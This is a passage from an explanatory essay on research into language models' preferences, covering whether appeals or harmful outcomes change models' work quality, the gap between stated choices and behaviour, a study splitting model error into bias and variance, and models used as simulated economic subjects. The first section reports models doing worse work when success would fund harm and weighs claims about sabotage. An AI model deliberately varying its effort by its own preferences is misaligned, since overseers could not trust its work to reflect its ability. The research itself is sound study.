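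| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the work from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for special effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. The models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring outcomes. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect may come from safety training rather than the fitted ranking.

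Some preferences carry over into behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that the recipient of a donation affects how long models persist at the task that leads to it. What models prefer can also change with the setting. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games.

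So stated choices and behaviour agree only in part. A fitted utility function may predict which option a model will pick or recommend, but it is a poor guide to how hard the model will work to bring that option about. Using the function to predict that GPT-4o would sabotage work that benefits Americans would go well beyond the evidence.

### Systematic and incoherent errors

Worries about AI as a utility maximiser usually concern a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into squared bias, which comes from the average answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from the answers differing from one another.

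If kitchen scales always show 104 grams for a 100-gram bag of flour, the squared bias is 16 and the variance is 0. If they show 96 grams half the time and 104 the other half, the average is correct, so the squared bias is 0 and the variance is 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the incoherent share of their errors. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because harder questions take longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the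 hardest questions was noisy.

The incoherent share of a model's error can rise even as the model gets less erratic. If its squared bias falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and its variance from 0.3 to 0.2, the incoherent share rises from 38 to 67 per cent. Averaging several answers reduces the variance, but an AI can't do this with actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks can't fully support this, because nearly all had a correct answer and, as they acknowledge, the training objectives matched what people wanted. They expect that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The study also measures success at tasks rather than consistency of preferences, and a chess program with the same goal in every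 game may still lose in a different way each time.

### Language models in place of people

Economists can also use language models in place of human subjects in experiments. The economist John Horton proposed this in 2023 and called the simulated subject *homo silicus*. An economist might tell a model that it is a farmer, offer it £1 out of £10 in an ultimatum game and see whether it refuses.

The language model is almost the opposite of a thin agent because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. It may respond to pride, custom or fairness without the economist having to choose those motives, but the economist doesn't know what the model contains. If economic man accepts a penny and real people don't, the economist knows the agent had only one motive and can add another. If the language model refuses the £1, it may be reproducing something like pride, or it may be repeating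 the published results of ultimatum games.

Comparisons with human data give reasons for caution. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a study by Goli and Singh in which models were less patient than people when choosing between money now and money later. The models' low loss aversion would also mislead an economist who used them to study taxi drivers with income targets. Chawla and colleagues mention other researchers who compared models' survey answers with US census data and found systematic distortions.

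Mazeika and colleagues used simulated people to change a model's preferences. They gave Llama 3.3 70B profiles based on census data, had it vote as six citizens on each question, and trained a smaller model on the votes. The smaller model's agreement with the simulated majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. This shows that training can change the preferences a model expresses, but not that real citizens would have voted the same way.

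A model can also reflect the majority's preferences and leave out everyone else's. In the human answers about the runaway car, Chawla and colleagues estimated that 59 per cent of comparisons came from a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, and 26 per cent from one that favoured doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the first. An economist who asked it the same questions a thousand times would find almost no trace of the second.
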